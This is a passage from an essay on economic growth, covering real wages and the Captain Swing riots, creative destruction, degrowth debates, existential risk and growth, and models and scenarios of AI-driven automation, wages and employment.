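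In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (2020), Crafts disputes much of this. Using newer data, Crafts finds that output per worker rose about 38 percent between 1780 and 1840, and that the gap between output and wages was narrow until 1820. Crafts also finds that labour's share hardly changed, and that capital gained mainly at the expense of landowners.

The disagreement over labour's share depends on how one adjusts wages for inflation. An employer compares the wage with the price of what the firm sells, while a worker compares it with the price of food and rent. British factories made cotton cloth ever more cheaply, but workers spent much of their pay on other things. Wages could therefore keep up with the value of what workers produced while buying them little more than before. Crafts is probably right that labour's share should be calculated using the employer's comparison.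 The worker's comparison matters more for political peace, and by that measure wages lagged behind output in both accounts.

Other historians estimate that real wages rose by 35 percent or more between 1780 and 1840, which would remove most of the gap. Averages can also hide large losses for some workers. In *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market*, Allen (2021) still finds that the average wage was flat between 1770 and 1840, while inequality among wage earners grew.

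### The Captain Swing riots

Farm labourers in the south and east of England were among those who lost. Threshing, which separates grain from the rest of the plant, had been their main winter work. In the early nineteenth century farmers began to buy threshing machines driven by horses or water, which did months of work in a few weeks. From the summer of 1830 labourers smashed the machines, burned farm buildings and sent landlords threatening letters signed with the invented name "Captain Swing". There were about 3,000 riots in two years, the largest wave of unrest in England since 1700, according to research quoted in Conversable Economist's *The Captain Swing Riots* (2019).

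Rioters attacked the machines, but the machines may not have caused the riots. Parishes with many machines may have had other grievances, and farmers may have avoided buying machines where they feared trouble. To address this problem, Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, used differences in soil. Heavy soils suited wheat, the crop for which the machines were most useful, so parishes with more heavy soil tended to have more machines for reasons unrelated to the labourers' mood. These parishes also had more riots, so Caprettini and Voth concluded that the machines were an important cause.

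The method works only if heavy soil affected unrest only through the machines. That is debatable, because wheat-growing areas may have had less winter work even before the machines arrived. Still, the method gives much stronger evidence than simply comparing places with and without machines.

Caprettini and Voth also found less rioting where labourers could get other work. The machines led to more rioting where landowners had enclosed common land, which deprived poor families of grazing and fuel. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Voth compared the riots to a wildfire. He said someone will always throw a match, so the important question is why the forest was dry enough to burn.

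Courts hanged 19 people and sent almost 500 to Australia, and in 1832 Parliament gave more men the vote. Britain remained stable in the sense that governments still changed hands by accepted rules, but the labourers suffered greatly.

### Speed, distribution and disappointment

The speed of growth predicts political peace poorly. Of the G7 countries, the United States grew fastest between 1991 and 2019, both in total and per person. In January 2021 a crowd stormed its Capitol to stop Congress from confirming the result of a presidential election. Japan's growth was less than a third of America's, and nothing comparable happened there. Such comparisons leave out a great deal, including the countries' parties, courts and history, but they make it hard to argue that rich democracies need any particular rate of growth to stay peaceful.

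There is better evidence that political peace depends on how gains and losses are distributed. Friedman's theory is about the majority's living standards, and Japan and Italy differ most in the job prospects of the young. The Swing riots are the strongest evidence, because Caprettini and Voth could compare parishes in the same country at the same time. The same threshing machines caused more unrest where people who lost their work had nothing else to live on.

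Disappointed expectations may also matter, but they are harder to separate from actual losses. Young Italians after 2008 had expected lives like their parents', but many were also out of work. The labourers of 1830 suffered more from losing the winter work their families depended on than from disappointment at slow wage growth. Chinoy and colleagues' finding that downward mobility did not clearly make people's thinking more zero-sum is another reason for some caution about this explanation.

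Still, expectations affect how a country should approach zero growth. If people mind stagnation mainly because they had expected to get richer, the danger to political peace is greatest when growth first ends and should fade as new generations grow up expecting less. On Friedman's theory, the danger would not fade, because people who only match their parents' living standards would keep comparing themselves with their neighbours. Japan's experience fits the more hopeful view, though it is only one country.

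Growth makes it easier to compensate people who lose. Suppose automation raises output from 100 to 115 in a year, and a tenth of workers lose their jobs. If wages were 60 percent of output at the start, replacing all the lost pay would cost 6, less than half of the extra 15. Everyone else could still be better off than before. But growth doesn't guarantee that the displaced workers will be compensated, and if they aren't, a boom could bring the kind of unrest that England had in 1830.

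## The case that growth drives progress

Many economists defend growth for a reason that has little to do with political peace. They think it has given people longer and better lives, and that a country which stopped growing would miss further improvements. The argument has four steps:

1. Living standards, health and knowledge have risen along with growth, and people are better off for it.
2. Growth continues only as long as innovation does.
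3. Firms innovate only if success pays and if new firms can replace old ones.
4. An economy arranged to do without growth would therefore innovate less.

Joel Mokyr, Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for their work on the second and third steps.

### Why modern growth has lasted

Incomes in Britain and Sweden hardly grew from the early fourteenth century to the early eighteenth, even though the printing press and other inventions spread. Over the past 200 years, income per person in both countries has grown about 1.5 percent a year. The Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025) summarises Mokyr's explanation. Early inventors often knew that something worked without knowing why, which made it hard to improve. After the Scientific Revolution, science and technology began to advance each other.

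Mokyr's Nobel lecture, *The Past and Future of Innovation* (2025), gives several examples. Evangelista Torricelli discovered atmospheric pressure in 1643, Otto von Guericke built a vacuum pump, and their work led to the steam engine. In 1830 Joseph Jackson Lister made a microscope lens that removed blurring and false colours. Scientists could then see bacteria clearly, which helped them discover that germs cause disease.

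Conversable Economist's *Is Progress Sustainable?* (2026) quotes Mokyr on why he thinks only new knowledge can sustain growth. Countries can also grow by accumulating machines, trading more or improving their institutions, but each has diminishing returns.

New knowledge may have the same problem. The number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2010. Mokyr replies that better science brings harder discoveries within reach, but admits he can't be sure.

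This history is good evidence that innovation causes growth, but weaker evidence that innovation needs growth. Whether a country can afford universities and laboratories depends on how rich it is, not on how fast it is getting richer. Mokyr writes that the rewards motivating scientists today are secure jobs, prizes, fame and, for very few, riches. A country with a constant income could still offer all of these.

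### How creative destruction works

Companies are a different matter, because they pay for research in the hope of profit. Creative destruction is the process in which new products and methods displace old ones. The economist Joseph Schumpeter made the term famous in 1942, and Aghion and Howitt turned the idea into a mathematical model in 1992. In its simplest form, the model works like this:

1. One firm holds the patent on the best version of a product and earns a monopoly profit.
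2. Other firms pay researchers to find a better version.
3. One of them succeeds and takes over the market. The old leader's profit disappears.
4. Researchers now try to improve on the new version, so each innovation builds on the last.

The value of becoming the leader depends on how long the lead is likely to last:

value of an innovation = *π* / (*r* + *λz*)

Here *π* is the leader's yearly profit, *r* is the interest rate and *z* is the amount of research that rivals do. *λ* (lambda) measures how productive their research is, so *λz* is the average number of innovations per year. With a profit of $10 million, 5 percent interest and an innovation every five years on average (*λz* = 0.2), the lead is worth $40 million. If rivals do enough research to innovate every two and a half years, the lead is worth about $22 million. Firms add researchers until the expected gain from one more no longer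 exceeds the cost, and this determines how much research the economy does.

In *The Economics of Creative Destruction*, Aghion's Nobel lecture, the resulting growth rate is:

*g* = *λz* × ln *γ*

*γ* (gamma) is the size of each improvement. If each innovation raises output by 10 percent and one arrives every five years, the economy grows about 1.9 percent a year. To grow twice as fast with improvements of the same size, it has to replace its leading firms twice as often.

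Growth can therefore be steady for a whole country while severely disrupting particular firms and workers. More than 10 percent of American companies go out of business every year, and about as many start up. Employees of the companies that close may lose the use of skills that only the old product required, much as the farm labourers of 1830 lost their winter threshing work. Aghion recommends "flexicurity", in which employers can hire and fire easily while the state supports people between jobs.

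The model also explains why growth can be too slow. An innovator profits only until someone does better, but society keeps the knowledge, so firms do less research than would be best for everyone. The theory doesn't imply that faster growth is always better, though. Growth can be too fast because a firm with a slightly better product can take the leader's whole $10 million profit, even though customers gain much less.

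In *The Creative Destruction Approach to Growth Economics* (2023), Aghion and Howitt describe the central contradiction of a market economy as firms innovating to earn large profits, then using those profits to keep out the next innovator. They think this helps explain why American productivity growth has fallen since 2005, and they want stronger competition policy. If they are right, a country could innovate more without spending more on research.

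### Mokyr and Aghion on degrowth

Neither laureate engages much with the literature on degrowth. Mokyr's slides list "de-growth" advocates with anti-vaccine movements as examples of "conspiracy theories and crackpot beliefs". According to Stegeman, the published lecture attributes degrowth to loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. Even if loss aversion did explain why people support degrowth, that would not show they are wrong.

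Mokyr's final argument is better. Climate change and population ageing will be very expensive and probably irreversible, so people will need new technology to cope with them. He concludes that growth is "inevitable if humankind is to cope with the threats". This is a strong case for inventing heat-resistant crops or machines that help carers, but it doesn't show that a country's total output must rise, because the country could produce more of these things and less of others.

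Aghion and Howitt object to negative growth as a climate policy. They write that GDP fell 35 percent during France's first Covid lockdown but carbon emissions fell only 8 percent, so degrowth would be like a permanent lockdown. They prefer green innovation, with carbon taxes and subsidies to redirect firms that would otherwise keep improving dirty technologies.

Stegeman replies that the lockdown was a sudden, uncoordinated shock, whereas degrowth supporters want to shrink particular activities such as aviation and fossil energy. The objection is fair, because the lockdown closed theatres and restaurants, which emit little, while people went on heating their homes. The lockdown shows that shrinking an economy indiscriminately is a poor way to cut emissions, but it provides little evidence about a planned reduction and even less about zero growth.

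### Wellbeing in rich countries

The first step of the argument is easiest to defend for poor countries. In their review of post-growth research, Kallis and colleagues discuss two reasons why growth might stop improving lives in rich countries. People may get used to higher incomes and compare themselves with neighbours who are also getting richer. Growth may also bring costs, such as pollution and congestion, that cancel its benefits.

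The best-known evidence for the first reason is the Easterlin paradox. Richer people and people in richer countries report being happier, but over long periods a country's happiness does not clearly rise with its income. Kallis and colleagues note that other researchers dispute this and that the result depends on the countries, period and measure of wellbeing. They also report that happiness falls with income when GDP falls but does not rise with income when GDP rises. If so, a recession would harm people even in a country where growth no longer helped them.

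To support the second reason, they cite the Genuine Progress Indicator (GPI), which adds benefits and subtracts damage that GDP leaves out. World GPI per person peaked in 1978. But the indicator depends heavily on how its designers price things such as pollution. World life expectancy has risen from about 60 to 73 years since 1978, which is hard to reconcile with half a century of no progress.

John Burn-Murdoch's Financial Times column *The shrinking arguments for degrowth* (2026) reports new evidence against a plateau in life satisfaction. People may change what they mean by a score of 7 out of 10 as their country gets richer. When researchers adjusted for this by using people's answers about whether they were doing better than in the past, life satisfaction kept rising with GDP per person, even in countries as rich as the United States. The adjustment addresses a weakness in the older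 surveys, but people may misremember how satisfied they used to be, and the correlation can't show that growth caused the rise.

Some of the disagreement comes from confusing a plateau with diminishing returns. Suppose every doubling of income adds half a point to life satisfaction. Going from $10,000 to $20,000 then helps as much as going from $50,000 to $100,000, although the second increase is five times as large. On a graph with income in dollars, the line looks almost flat at high incomes, but it keeps rising. Growth in a rich country would still raise life satisfaction, but the same money would do far more good for poorer people.

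Kallis and colleagues also find that public health programmes and other public services have done more than income to improve social outcomes. Growth can help pay for such services, but it doesn't guarantee that a government will provide them.

### Compounding over generations and the needs of poor countries

The American economist Tyler Cowen makes the strongest long-run case for growth. In *Stubborn Attachments* (2018), he argues that people should give great weight to the welfare of future generations, and that small differences in growth matter enormously to them. An economy that grows 2 percent a year will, after a century, be about 2.7 times as large as one that started at the same size and grew 1 percent a year. Cowen calculates that if American growth had been one percentage point lower each year from 1870 to 1990, Americans in 1990 would have been no richer than Mexicans were.

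Diminishing returns weaken this argument. Over a century, income doubles about 1.4 times at 1 percent annual growth and about 2.9 times at 2 percent. If each doubling adds equally to wellbeing, the faster growth brings about twice the improvement, which is a large difference but much smaller than the difference in income.

In the book, Cowen wants to maximise "Wealth Plus" rather than GDP itself. Wealth Plus includes leisure, unpaid work at home and a pleasant environment, and Cowen would pursue it only within the limits of human rights and environmental sustainability. A country that used its higher productivity to work less could do well by this standard while its GDP stayed flat.

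The case is much stronger for poor countries. Kallis and colleagues report that under existing arrangements, countries meet the first seven UN development goals, which include ending poverty and hunger, at a GDP of about $15,000 per person (in 2011 dollars, adjusted for local prices). A country that starts at $3,000 needs 81 years to reach this level if GDP per person grows 2 percent a year, and 33 years if it grows 5 percent. The threshold is also close to average world income in the late 2010s, so redistribution alone could have brought every country up to it only by making all countries almost equally rich.

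Most post-growth writers accept this. Stegeman says they want material growth to continue for the poorer half of humanity. The remaining dispute is whether poor countries would do as well if rich ones stopped growing. Rich countries buy exports from poor ones and develop vaccines and machines that poor countries later adopt. But Kallis and colleagues cite research suggesting that rich countries owe part of their living standards to underpaid workers in poorer ones, and they regard the future relationship between rich and poor countries as an open question. Losing export markets seems the more serious danger, since rich countries could keep inventing without growing.

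### Whether faster growth could make humanity safer

Some technologies, such as nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, could destroy civilisation. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) that slower technological progress would usually increase this risk, because humanity would spend longer at each dangerous stage.

In their first model, the yearly risk of catastrophe depends only on the level of technology. If *X* is the sum of the risks over all future years, the chance of survival is *e*^(−*X*). For example, if the risk is 0.1 percent a year for the next 50 years and 0.3 percent a year for the 50 after that, and new technology then removes it, *X* is 0.2 and the chance of survival is about 82 percent.

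| Scenario | Years at 0.1 percent | Years at 0.3 percent | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal speed | 50 | 50 | 82 percent |
| Twice the speed | 25 | 25 | 90 percent |
| Technology stops now | No limit | 0 | 37 percent after 1,000 years, falling towards zero |
| Twice the speed, but safety still takes 100 years | 25 | 75 | 78 percent |

Doubling the speed brings the more dangerous stage forward by 25 years, so people alive at the time would see the risk go up. But the total risk over both stages falls, because each stage is shorter.

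Their second model adds economic policy. A government can reduce the risk by giving up some consumption, perhaps by banning a dangerous process or paying for pandemic detection. A rich society gives up consumption more easily than a poor one and has more to lose in a catastrophe. The risk may therefore rise at first and then fall as people become rich enough to pay for safety. *Stagnation is the real risk* (2020), a post on Cowen's blog, recommended an early essay by Aschenbrenner on this idea.

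The argument assumes that danger comes from the level of technology, not the speed of change. If safety requires something that progress can't speed up, such as a treaty that takes a century to negotiate, faster progress only lengthens the most dangerous stage (last row of the table). Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a similar mathematical example, in which accelerating everything except safety reduces the chance of survival to zero.

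Developing a technology can also be dangerous in itself. If a risky experiment is equally likely to go wrong whenever it is done, doing it sooner doesn't change the total risk, while never doing it avoids that risk. If running several experiments at once is more dangerous than running them in sequence, speed adds to the risk. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) still conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is usually above zero and could easily be high.

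Mokyr is usually an optimist, but in *Is Technology Our Enemy?* (2025) he writes that technology is advancing faster than people's understanding of it, and that this gap may be humanity's greatest risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue convincingly that stopping technological progress would not be safe once dangerous technologies exist. Their case for speeding it up is weaker, because governments may not learn any faster just because laboratories do.

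### Whether growth is good and whether institutions need it

Burn-Murdoch's column appeared in June 2026 and drew several replies. In *A response to the Financial Times*, Parrique (2026) summarises it as a five-step argument and disputes every step. In that summary, growth reduces environmental damage, ends poverty, raises all wages and improves wellbeing, so degrowth is a terrible idea.

Stegeman takes a different approach, arguing that Burn-Murdoch, Mokyr and Aghion confuse two questions: whether growth improves people's lives, and whether institutions need it to keep working. Someone can give any combination of answers:

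| | Institutions need growth | Institutions can do without growth |
|---|---|---|
| Growth is worth having | Pursue growth, and reform institutions in case it slows | Welcome growth, but accept years without it |
| Growth is not worth its costs | Reform institutions before growth ends | Stop pursuing growth now |

Burn-Murdoch's evidence bears on the choice between the rows, but not on the choice between the columns.

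Stegeman is less convincing when he says that both Nobel lectures, by assuming that people always want more consumption and that nature sets no limits, make growth good by definition. Aghion and Howitt's 1992 model treats extra consumption as equally valuable at any income, but growth in the model can still be too fast. Mokyr's argument is historical and needs no such assumption. Stegeman also says that none of the three laureates argues that growth is necessary, but Mokyr argues that it is needed to cope with climate change and ageing.

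### Innovation while GDP stands still

The fourth step of the argument fails if innovation can continue in an economy with constant output, which could happen in at least three ways. First, people could use higher productivity to work less, as Mill hoped. Japan did this in part, since its output per hour grew faster than its total output. Second, new products could replace old ones without adding to total spending, as when solar power replaces coal. Third, some improvements hardly affect GDP, such as Ignaz Semmelweis's nineteenth-century discovery that far fewer mothers died if doctors washed their hands.

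The third way is partly a matter of measurement. If statisticians could count every improvement in quality, some economies with flat GDP would turn out to be growing.

Firms would still have a reason to innovate without economic growth, because in Aghion and Howitt's model the reward comes from taking over an existing market. For example, a firm that could gain $10 million a year by replacing the leader would gain it whether or not the rest of the economy was growing. The reward would shrink if a country ended growth by limiting profits or large incomes. Some post-growth writers support a maximum income, which could discourage people from starting risky companies.

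Even without such limits, research would gradually become harder to pay for. Suppose GDP stays flat, a country spends 3 percent of it on research, and researchers' pay rises 1.5 percent a year along with productivity. After 35 years, that 3 percent will buy about 40 percent fewer hours of research. To keep the hours constant, the country would have to raise the share to about 5 percent, leaving about 2 percent less for everything else. The country could afford this, but firms with flat sales may not choose to spend more, so governments would probably have to pay for much of the increase. They would have to pay still more if discoveries keep getting harder to make, and less if AI makes research cheaper.

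## How much growth automation could bring, and what happens to work

AI could speed up growth in two ways. It could make research cheaper, and it could replace workers who produce ordinary goods and services.

Most inventions speed up growth only for a while. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, give the example of the light bulb. Productivity grew faster while people were adopting it, but once everyone had electric light, growth returned to its old rate. If AI made an economy 30 percent more productive over ten years and then stopped improving, annual growth would be about 2.7 percentage points higher during that decade and no higher afterwards. Growth stays high only if each year's extra output helps produce the next year's.

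### Machines that replace workers

An economy with a fixed number of workers can't normally grow for long just by adding machines. A builder with one driver gains little from a second excavator. If excavators could drive themselves, the builder could use many more of them and buy still more out of the profits.

Trammell and Korinek analyse this with a production function, a formula for how much an economy produces with given amounts of capital and labour. A simple version is:

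output = (0.4 × *K*^*q* + 0.6 × *L*^*q*)^(1/*q*), where *q* = 1 − 1/*σ*

*K* is capital and *L* is labour, both relative to today's amounts, and 0.4 and 0.6 are their current shares of income. *σ* (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily capital and labour can replace each other. If *σ* is below 1, a shortage of workers limits output, however many machines there are. If *σ* is above 1, adding machines is enough to keep output growing, even without more workers.

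The table shows what happens if capital grows a hundredfold while labour and technology stay the same.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output | Labour share | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 times today's | 99 percent | 2.7 times today's |
| 1 | 6.3 times | 60 percent | 6.3 times |
| 2 | 21 times | 13 percent | 4.6 times |
| Perfect substitutes | 41 times | 1.5 percent | Unchanged |

Wages more than quadruple in the third row even though labour's share collapses, so a falling labour share doesn't have to mean falling pay. In the last row, workers get none of the extra output. Trammell and Korinek put today's elasticity at no more than 1, and their main question is whether AI will raise it.

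If machines could do all the work, investment alone could sustain rapid growth. Suppose each machine produces output worth 40 percent of its cost every year, its owners reinvest half of that output, and 5 percent of machines wear out annually. The stock of machines then grows 15 percent a year, and output eventually grows at the same rate. If better technology raised each machine's annual output to 60 percent of its cost, growth would rise to 25 percent.

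Natural resources would slow the growth that automation brings. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, long-run growth equals the rate of technological progress divided by the share of income that goes to things people can't accumulate. Today that is mainly labour, which receives about two-thirds of income, so technological progress of 1 percent a year gives growth of 1.5 percent. Under full automation only natural resources would be left, and they receive about 5 percent of income, so the same progress would give growth of 20 percent. This assumes that their share stays at 5 percent, but if land or energy became the new bottleneck, the share would rise and growth would slow.

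Robots don't have to get cheaper for full automation to happen eventually. If a robot that can do a certain job costs $100 an hour and a worker costs $40, firms will hire the worker. But if wages grow 2 percent a year, the robot will be cheaper after about 46 years.

### Machines that do research

Automated research could speed up growth even if people still did most other work. The size of the effect depends on how quickly good ideas run out. Trammell and Korinek use an estimate for the American economy which implies that a permanent doubling of research effort eventually improves technology by about 26 percent. If machines do the research, a more productive economy can build more of them. The first 26 percent gain therefore leads to more research, which adds about 8 percent. Each later round adds less, and technology ends up about 41 percent better in total.

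Research has been much more productive in computing. For software, and even more for computer chips, past data suggest that each round of improvement could be larger than the last, in which case progress would keep accelerating until something else limited it. Trammell and Korinek also calculate that if AI software were as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. The capacity of those chips had been doubling about every ten months.

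More researchers might not help much if experiments have to be run one after another, or if progress requires data that only the wider economy can generate. Creative destruction is another limit, because a company that expects to lose its market to a better product within weeks has little reason to pay for an innovation.

### How slow tasks limit the total

Most products require many different tasks, and a faster machine for one task doesn't speed up the others. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) calls the slow tasks "weak links". A desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is nowhere near 100 million times as productive.

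Suppose every product needs a fixed amount of each task. If machines do some tasks at no cost and workers move to the rest, output can rise at most to:

today's output / share of work that still needs people

Automating half of all work doubles output, automating 90 percent raises it tenfold, and automating 99 percent raises it a hundredfold. Automating the last few tasks therefore adds far more output than automating the first half.

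This helps explain why automation has gone on for so long without speeding up growth. If firms automate 2 percent of the remaining human work each year, output grows about 2 percent a year. To get 15 percent growth, they would have to automate 13 percent of the remaining work every year.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, measured how much automation contributed to past American growth. They found that its main benefit came from moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. Their simulations of future growth are preliminary and show how long weak links might delay an acceleration. According to a critical essay, *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, the simulations imply that output would be only 4 percent higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable after 2100.

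In a model from *AI and explosive growth redux*, by the research group Epoch AI, growth may exceed 20 percent a year once AI has automated just 30 percent of tasks. This seems nearly the opposite of the previous result, but the two conflict less than they appear to. If tasks must be done in fixed proportions, automating 30 percent of work raises output by up to 43 percent. An economy that did this over two years would grow about 20 percent a year, then slow down unless automation continued. Much of the disagreement may therefore be about how fast automation will spread.

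### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios for 2030

The speed of adoption is also central to *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), the Anthropic Institute paper with the 15 percent growth scenario. In the paper's model, AI can affect only the tasks in cognitive occupations, such as management, sales and office work, which employ 62 percent of American workers. All other workers in the model, including electricians and care assistants, are safe from automation until 2030 because it leaves out advances in robotics.

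In the model, AI lowers the cost of cognitive tasks, so the economy produces more. Firms then need fewer cognitive workers. These workers' wages fall too slowly to keep them all employed, so firms lay some off. The extra output also creates demand for other kinds of work, but people who lose office jobs need time to find jobs as electricians, for example. The model's elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, so the tasks that AI can't do still limit output.

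All the scenarios start in mid-2026, when the model has AI doing about 1.4 percent of the work that people used to do. They differ in what happens next:

| Assumption for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all workers' tasks that AI can affect | 20 percent | 30 percent | 50 percent |
| Share of that work for which people use AI | 20 percent | 40 percent | 60 percent |
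| Resulting share of all work done with AI | 4 percent | 12 percent | 30 percent |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35 percent | 57 percent | 123 percent |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | 50 percent | 75 percent | 90 percent |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

The extreme scenario also makes it hardest for displaced workers to change occupation. The results are:

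| Result at the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 2.0 percent | 2.4 percent | 5.4 percent | 15.4 percent |
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6 percent | +8.3 percent | +32.4 percent |
| Labour share | 60.0 percent | 59.4 percent | 56.1 percent | 45.2 percent |
| Cognitive wages compared with no AI | – | +0.4 percent | −0.3 percent | −11.5 percent |
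| Other wages compared with no AI | – | +1.1 percent | +5.9 percent | +33.6 percent |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9 percent | 2.9 percent | 4.5 percent | 17.9 percent |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8 percent | 3.9 percent | 4.6 percent | 11.9 percent |

In the extreme scenario, GDP is almost a third higher than it would be without AI, but total labour income is only 0.5 percent higher. Almost all the extra income goes to owners of capital. A pay-as-you-go pension scheme would therefore collect about as much in contributions as it would without AI. Electricians do very well, while nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

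Unlike the self-sustaining growth in Trammell and Korinek's models, the 15 percent growth in this scenario comes from a rise in AI's share of work, from 1.4 to 30 percent in three and a half years. Automated research contributes almost nothing by 2030, although Korinek and colleagues think the model probably understates its effect. Without robots or much faster research, growth would have to slow once AI had taken over most cognitive work.

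### How robust the scenarios are

Wages depend heavily on how quickly firms can add capital such as data centres. In the extreme scenario, the average wage would be 10 percent higher than without AI if a 1 percent rise in what capital earns brought in 3 percent more capital, as the model assumes. If it brought in only 1 percent more, the average wage would be 9 percent lower than without AI, because owners of scarce capital would take more of the gain. With unlimited capital at today's returns, it would be 30 percent higher.

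The flexibility of wages determines whether cognitive workers lose pay or jobs. With fully flexible wages, they earn 42 percent less than they would without AI, but only 2.6 percent are unemployed. With very rigid wages, those who keep their jobs earn slightly more than they would without AI, but 24 percent are unemployed.

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026 and put their answers into the model. The median respondent expected AI to match professionals at six of eight listed tasks by 2030, but thought people would use it for only 40 percent of the work it could do. The answers implied median growth of 5.3 percent and median unemployment of 4.6 percent, close to the substantial scenario. About 30 percent of respondents expected AI to save no time at all on tasks that suited it, while 49 percent expected it to at least halve the time. Public expectations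 are weak evidence about what will happen.

Anthropic sells AI and benefits if people believe it will transform the economy. To measure which jobs AI affects, the paper also relies partly on records of how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. But it publishes its equations, gives no scenario a probability, and includes a modest scenario close to sceptical economists' estimates. The company's commercial interest is more likely to have influenced the inputs than the arithmetic, and the inputs matter a great deal. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* describes two influential 2024 papers that used the same formula but reached very different forecasts because their inputs differed.

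The model also leaves out robots, which would add to growth, and the possibility of a financial crisis or a fall in consumer spending, either of which would reduce it. Data from the past few years can't yet show which scenario is right, because the scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027. Korinek told Axios that the next year or two would show how rapidly AI was improving and spreading.

### The case for 4 to 5 percent

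Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, expect AI's abilities to keep improving explosively, but doubt that GDP will grow explosively too. They consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. That is close to the substantial scenario, so they mainly disagree with people who expect something like the extreme one.

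They advise thinking about how large the economy would become before thinking about its growth rate. An economy that grows 4.7 percent a year doubles in 15 years. One that grows 16.6 percent a year becomes ten times as large in 15 years and a hundred times as large in 30. Converting rates to levels helps catch careless forecasts, but intuition about which levels are plausible is not good evidence. Few people in the 1820s would have believed that average British incomes could rise more than tenfold in 200 years.

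Moll and Imas accept that an ordinary textbook model can produce explosive growth. They argue that such growth would require five assumptions to hold together:

1. Firms automate quickly across the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that machines produce.
3. Someone buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy much economic value.
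5. AI automates research, so technology improves explosively.

The history of electricity supports their doubts about the first assumption. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* notes that the first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam as a power source in the American economy until 1920. AI software can spread faster than electric motors did because people already own the computers and phones they need to use it. But firms still have to reorganise their work around it, and automating physical jobs requires building robots.

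The second assumption is probably the most important, because GDP growth depends on what people buy. Suppose people spend half their money on automated goods, whose output grows 30 percent a year, and half on things whose output grows 2 percent. GDP grows 16 percent. But Baumol's cost disease applies here too, on a larger scale. If automated goods become so cheap that people spend only a tenth of their money on them, GDP growth falls to 4.8 percent, even though output of those goods still grows 30 percent a year.

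Imas's essay *What will be scarce?* predicts that people will spend more of their money in a "relational sector", where part of the value comes from the person who provides the service. Live performance and childcare are plausible examples. This spending would slow GDP growth but keep people in work.

Automation might also make GDP a poor guide to how much life was improving. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, points out that technology could in principle develop many times faster without much change in real GDP growth.

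The third assumption concerns demand and investment, which could fail even if the technology worked perfectly. The fourth is hard to quantify. The fifth matters less for a short boom than Moll and Imas suggest, since growth reaches 15.4 percent in the extreme scenario with almost no contribution from automated research. Their argument is therefore stronger against predictions of decades of double-digit growth than against predictions of a short boom.

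According to Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Moll and Andrew Ho bet $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill and two others. MacAskill's side wins if American real GDP per person rises at least 15 percent in a single year by the end of 2033. The stakes make the bet fair if the chance of that is 20 percent. The odds are an imperfect measure of what either side believes, because MacAskill's side would win only in a much richer world, where the money would be worth less to them.

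Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) offer the best response to this scepticism. They examined nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and found that none decisively ruled it out. Double-digit growth is possible if machines can replace nearly all human work, but there are good reasons to doubt that this will happen throughout the economy within 15 years.

### Wages when growth no longer needs workers

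In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo considers a more distant future in which computers can do every kind of economically valuable work. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, without which growth would stall, from supplementary work, which the economy could grow without. Energy production is probably a bottleneck, while live theatre is probably supplementary. As computing power expands, all bottleneck work is automated, but people may still do some supplementary work.

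Wages then depend on the value of the computing power that could do the same job. Suppose 100 people and 900 computers do the same work, and each produces $40 of output an hour. Total output is $40,000 an hour, and the people receive 10 percent of it. If the number of computers grows to 9,000, output rises to $364,000 an hour. Each person still earns $40 an hour, but their combined share falls to about 1 percent. If all the people then stopped working, output would fall by only about 1 percent.

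In Restrepo's model, average wages still end up higher than before such AI existed, because workers could always ignore the computers and trade with one another as they used to. They would therefore accept a new arrangement only if it paid them more as a group. This argument is sound if production needs only labour and computing power. In reality, workers also need land, tools and energy, and they might have to compete with machines for them.

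Trammell and Korinek show how this competition could reduce wages. If robots become very profitable, investors may build robots instead of the equipment that makes human workers productive. A huge population of robots could also lower wages by leaving less land for each worker. In their model with fixed resources, if machines are perfect substitutes for people and only machines improve, wages fall towards zero. If machines and people have somewhat different strengths, wages can rise or fall.

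The model in which full automation cut wages by about 85 percent also depends on such details. Trammell and Korinek point out that the same historical data are consistent with production functions that give quite different wages after full automation. Economists can't settle the question with past data, because no economy has been fully automated.

### How far growth and jobs could separate

The most consistent result across the models is that growth from machines replacing people nearly always shifts income from workers to owners. Trammell and Korinek found an exception in which machines build other machines but people still help make consumer goods, and labour's share of income stays constant. They treat it as a special case because it requires an elasticity of exactly 1 in consumer goods.

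These studies differ more on wages, and they show very little about long-run employment. Much of the unemployment in Korinek and colleagues' scenarios is temporary, because displaced workers can eventually find other jobs. Restrepo mostly assumes, as do Trammell and Korinek, that wages adjust until everyone who wants a job has one. If the resulting wage were too low to live on, many people would have no useful job to take, however fast the economy grew.

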